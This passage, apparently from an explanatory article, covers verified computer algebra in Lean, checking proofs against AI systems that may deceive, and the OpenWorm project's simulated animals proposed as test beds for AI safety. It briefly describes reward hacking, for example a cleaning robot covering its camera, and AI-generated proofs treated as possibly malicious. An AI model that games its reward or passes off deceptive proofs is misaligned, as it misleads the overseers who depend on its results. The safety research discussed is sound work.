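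Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including this one. This is a simple version of the flags Sarma and Hay wanted, but it shows only whether a proof relies on unchecked algebra, not how reliable that algebra is.

The fourth method, building the algebra system inside the prover, has also made progress. The leanprover library *hex*, which contains verified algebra written in Lean, covers matrices, determinants and a method for finding short vectors in lattices. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, dates the library's release to July 2026. The released parts cover only a small fraction of what Mathematica can do and omit symbolic integration, the subject of the paper's simplest example.

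### What a checked proof leaves open

A prover can confirm that a statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is the statement someone meant to prove. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", and prove it without proving anything about the Riemann hypothesis. For theorems not already stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, the guide requires an expert to confirm that the formal version matches the claim.

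The equation (x − 1)^2 / (x − 1) = 0 shows how easily this can go wrong. Mathlib defines any number divided by zero to be zero, which is convenient and causes no contradictions. Under that convention, x = 1 is a solution, and Lean will accept a proof that it is. To rule it out, the user has to add the condition that x − 1 is not zero. So a sound prover can accept the same answer that the faulty algebra system gives, because the formal equation means something slightly different from the one on paper.

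Deliberate deception is another problem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For these it recommends a tool called Comparator. A trusted person writes the theorem, and the AI system supplies the proof separately. Comparator then builds the proof in a sealed-off environment, confirms that the theorem has not changed, and rejects any axioms not on an approved list. It can also run the proof through several independently written checkers. This is a much better defence against a scheming AI system than confidence levels, but it still fails if the trusted person wrote the wrong theorem.

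Getting the theorem right is especially hard when it concerns an AI system's behaviour. Sarma and Hay hoped that math oracles would help researchers prove that other parts of an AI system meet their specifications. A sorting program's specification is a few lines long, but nobody knows how to write one for "acts in accordance with human values", which is why Sarma and Hay wanted machines to learn those values. A household robot whose planning software was proven to always find the most nutritious meal available could still cook the family pet, because the proof covers only what the specification includes.

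## OpenWorm and simulated animals as test beds for AI

Researchers can test how a system behaves without a complete specification of good behaviour. Sarma, Safron and Hay suggested in 2018 that some of these tests could use simulated animals. Their first example was OpenWorm, which Sarma had contributed to since at least 2015.

### Why a worm

*C. elegans* is a nematode about a millimetre long that lives in soil and eats bacteria. It usually has 302 neurons. In 1986, after 13 years of work, the biologist John White published a nearly complete map of their connections, called a connectome. The worm was the obvious animal to simulate first because, as Szigeti and colleagues noted in OpenWorm's first overview in 2014, no other animal had a connectome yet.

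According to OpenWorm's history of the field, earlier projects in Oregon and Tokyo tried to simulate the worm in the late 1990s but stopped well short of a whole worm. Around 2004 a group at Hiroshima University simulated a worm that backed away from a poke on the head. The group did not know how strong the connections between neurons were, so it used machine learning to find strengths that produced the right reaction.

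On 1 January 2010 the software engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate all 302 of the worm's neurons. A year later Idili, fellow engineer Matteo Cantarelli and Stephen Larson, a doctoral student in San Diego, started OpenWorm. The project's history also lists Timothy Busbice as a co-founder, but not Sarma. Andrey Palyanov and Sergey Khayrulin, who were already simulating the worm in Russia, joined almost immediately. By 2018 more than 90 volunteers in 16 countries had contributed, with no central source of funding.

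### From nerve to muscle to movement

OpenWorm is an integrative biological simulation, meaning that it joins separate models of an organism's parts. In the 2018 overview, Sarma and colleagues describe a chain of calculations:

1. A program called c302 builds a model of the nervous system from the connectome and from data on ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane.
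2. The team sets the activity of the neurons by hand, and c302 works out the resulting electrical activity in the muscles along the body wall.
3. This activity changes the amount of calcium in each muscle cell.
4. A second program, Sibernetic, turns the calcium signal into a force that contracts the muscle.
5. Sibernetic treats the body and the surrounding fluid as a mass of small particles that push on each other, and calculates how the contractions bend the worm.
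6. Other software compares the movement with videos of real worms.

Nobody knew how much detail the neurons needed, so Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018), who describe the program in *c302*, designed it to generate networks at several levels of detail. The more realistic versions use equations of a kind that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley developed for squid nerves:

C × dV/dt = I − Σ g × (V − E)

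V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, C is how much charge the membrane stores, and I is the current arriving from other neurons. Each type of ion channel adds a term to the sum, where g is how easily current passes through the channel and E is the voltage at which that current stops. g also changes with the voltage. The connectome helps determine I because it shows which neurons are connected, but it doesn't give C, g or E.

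In 2018 the virtual worm's signals went only from its nerves to its body, so its neurons would not have registered bumping into something. The team planned to add feedback from the body to the nerves and then simulate tap withdrawal, a reflex in which a worm crawls backwards when someone taps its dish.

### What the wiring diagram leaves out

Biologists make connectomes by slicing dead tissue and photographing it with an electron microscope. *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk, explains that the images do not show how strong a synapse is, when a neuron fires, or how either changes as the animal learns. For decades the main way to measure these was patch clamping, which involves placing an electrode on each neuron by hand. A skilled researcher can manage about three neurons at once.

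Guessing the missing values is risky because many combinations could produce the same behavior. If the only unknown about each connection were whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, 20 connections would allow 2^20 combinations, or about a million, and many of them might make a worm back away from a poke. The Hiroshima worm could therefore have reacted correctly even if its values were wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem, since many different goals can explain the same behavior.

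Worms also differ from each other. White's map combined data from five animals. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) points out that the data on wiring, molecules and activity come from different worms, which makes them hard to combine. Neurons also signal with molecules called neuropeptides, which can act on cells that the signaling neuron has no synapse with. A roadmap from OpenWorm (2026) lists 31,479 interactions between neuropeptides and their receptors that the simulation does not yet include.

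Sarma and colleagues found that patch-clamp data existed for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, so the project planned to model the others on similar channels in other organisms. Volunteers copied numbers from published graphs, and the project used search algorithms to look for parameters that fitted them.

### What Sarma contributed

Which parts of the work were Sarma's is unclear from both the 2018 overview, which has 19 authors, and the project's list of senior contributors. Other people are credited with the main components. Gleeson and colleagues developed c302, and Palyanov and Khayrulin were central to Sibernetic. Sarma's first authorship suggests that he played a large part in writing the overview, but it isn't evidence that he built the simulation.

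In the overview, Sarma and colleagues described a working prototype in which the simulated nervous system could move the simulated body, but they called its level of detail "inadequate for biological research". They hoped that biologists would eventually use the simulation to delete a neuron's connections, imitate a mutant, or predict a drug's effects.

Sarma's own interests are easiest to see in OpenWorm's testing. In *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation* (2015), Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues describe how the project adopted unit testing. Sarma and Hay later compared this practice to their confidence levels for computer algebra. A unit test might confirm that the project's database can add and remove an entry, or that every biological fact in it has a published source. A model validation test compares a whole model's output with experimental results. Scientific software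 needs both kinds of test, because a program can run exactly as its programmers intended and still model the worm inaccurately.

Sarma also wrote *Integrative biological simulation praxis* (2017) with Victor Faundez. Sarma's 2018 papers cite it for the definition of an integrative simulation and the observation that simulation has influenced biologists' thinking much less than engineers'. Judging by those citations, its main point is that a combined model should help biologists form and check hypotheses alongside experiments.

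### Three claims about animals and AI

In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma and colleagues argue that simulated simple animals can serve as platforms for AI research, that neuropsychology can inform value alignment, and that researchers should pursue the two together. The second claim restates the case for mammalian values. The first and third depend on simulating a series of increasingly complex animals.

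| Animal | Neurons, as given in the paper | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | Shows simple learning and memory |
| Fruit fly | About 100,000 | Navigates well and has specialised brain regions |
| Zebrafish | About 10 million | Researchers can image activity across a larva's whole brain |

For comparison, they put the human neocortex at about 10 billion neurons.

The three authors supported the first claim by arguing that small animals do things AI systems found hard. They wrote that a fly's navigation easily rivals that of the best autonomous vehicles, on a tiny fraction of the power. Once a simulation worked, AI researchers could drop the biological realism and modify the design freely. The authors also suspected that people learn concepts from few examples because those concepts are grounded in seeing, touching and moving, which would make a simulated body valuable.

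AI has since improved enormously through systems without bodies, including the language model that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. This weakens the case that advanced AI needs a body. A body might still help AI learn from less data, though, since language models still train on far more text than anyone could read.

The third claim rests on features that simple animals share with mammals. Insects have many of the same chemical motivation systems as vertebrates. The basal ganglia, which help control movement, exist in all vertebrates and may have a counterpart in insects. By studying simpler versions of these systems, researchers might learn how to build AI systems with stable, understandable goals.

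That is plausible for drives such as seeking food, but much less so for CARE, the tenderness towards offspring on Panksepp's list, because none of the three animals raises its young. Designers of a safe AI system would probably want CARE most, but they may not learn much about it from the series until it reaches mammals.

### Can a simulated fly become an addict?

Sarma and colleagues' most original proposal was to adapt existing AI safety tests to simulated animals. The tests are small virtual worlds in which researchers can check whether an agent avoids side effects or lets people interrupt it.

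Their example was reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A cleaning robot that gets points for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. Addiction is similar, because a drug can activate an animal's reward system without providing the food or company that the system evolved to make the animal seek. They asked whether some species are more prone to this than others, and whether extra modules in a simulated brain could reduce the risk.

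They did not design a test, but one could give a simulated fly a choice between food and a spot that stimulates its reward neurons directly. Researchers would record how often it starved, change one circuit, and run the same fly again. They can't rerun a real fly's life with a single change or easily record all its neurons while it decides.

However, the fly would need working senses, hunger, a reward system and the ability to learn. OpenWorm's 2018 worm could not sense its own body. The comparison with AI is also loose, because nobody designed the fly with a goal in mind, the way designers build a cleaning robot to get a clean room. Researchers could treat survival and reproduction as the fly's "intended" goal, but a circuit that helps a fly resist a drug might not help make a machine do what its designers intended. AI systems also hack their rewards, so researchers can study the problem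 in them directly.

The paper reports no experiment, and the authors called their perspective "largely descriptive". They described it as a position paper whose new contribution was to present existing biology as relevant to AI safety. By "coupling" the two programmes, they meant that the communities should talk to each other, not that one laboratory should do both. They expected the safety tests to be very difficult to build.

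They also argued that safety research should keep pace with these simulations, because biologists will keep improving them for their own purposes and the work might lead to powerful AI. They did not weigh the risk that a platform for understanding animal intelligence could also help people build dangerous AI sooner.

### Where the simulations stand

OpenWorm has moved slowly since 2018. The Asterisk essay, by someone who also works on simulating the worm, reports no substantial progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, and attributes this to a lack of data. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* still lists the one-way flow of signals from nerves to body as a critical limitation.

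OpenWorm's February 2026 roadmap gives the most detailed account of the simulation, which has 302 identical neurons, 95 muscles and about 100,000 particles. According to the roadmap, the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of a real worm's. But the run it describes covers only 15 milliseconds, and a crawling worm takes a second or more to complete one wave, so the frequency must come from longer runs. The roadmap also says that the software for comparing the simulation's movement with that of real worms is broken.

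The project planned to replace the identical neurons with 128 distinct types by September 2026 and to give the worm a sense of touch by December. A limited search found no confirmation that it had done either. The long-term goal is a simulated worm with all 959 body cells.

A lack of money is part of the problem. In May 2026 White, who had traced more than 7,000 synapses by hand, gave OpenWorm his share of a biomedical prize. Larson (2026), in *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm*, called it the largest single gift in the project's history. The money will pay for an update to an online worm viewer and for students' travel, but not for the missing measurements.

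Another team has already built a model, BAAIWorm (2024), in which the body sends information back to the brain. Peking University describes a simulated worm with 96 muscles that interacts with a three-dimensional environment in a closed loop, although its senses are still simplified. OpenWorm now plans to reuse some of BAAIWorm's ion channel models.

In 2024 a large consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu used it to build a model in which activating sugar-sensing neurons also activated the neurons that extend the mouthparts, as in a real fly. Shiu says the model is extremely simplified. Still, it made correct predictions without measurements from every cell, which suggests that some questions can be answered with much less detail than OpenWorm is aiming for.

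The animals that Sarma and colleagues chose are also practical to study. Asterisk notes that light microscopes can image less than a millimetre into living tissue, so worms, flies and larval zebrafish are the main candidates for recording a whole brain at once. The Transmitter reports that tools for mapping and stimulating neurons now work across the worm's entire nervous system.

OpenWorm has also begun applying AI to its worm simulations, releasing a prototype that uses language models to constrain and check them.

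### Simulated animals in the NeuroAI roadmap

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, the 2024 roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, cites the simulation paper in a chapter on "embodied digital twins". These are virtual animals with models trained on recordings of real brains and behaviour. This approach starts from recorded neural activity, whereas OpenWorm tries to reproduce that activity by modelling ion channels.

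Mineault and colleagues suggest that data from brains and bodies might steer AI towards the small share of intelligent systems that are safe for humans. They present the 2018 proposal as a way to study this, and say that the premise still needs careful examination. One reason to examine it is that a tiger has a brain and a body and learned to behave in the real world, but is not safe for humans.

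They treat detailed simulation as a separate and slower route, partly because of the computing it requires. In their examples, simulating one second of activity in 30,000 to 50,000 detailed neurons takes about 500 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). If computing time rose in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of activity in a zebrafish's 10 million neurons would take at least 100,000 core-hours. Simulating a day, which might not be long enough for an addiction to develop, would take more than 8 billion core-hours. Simpler neuron models would need far less computing, but researchers would then have to show that the missing detail did not affect the result.

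Mineault and colleagues recommend collecting every possible kind of data on the smallest suitable organism to find out how well its structure predicts its activity. They also want to use comparative neuroanatomy to identify the simplest animals that could help build human-aligned AI. Sarma and colleagues proposed starting with the worm, while the roadmap leaves open whether the right animal is a mammal.
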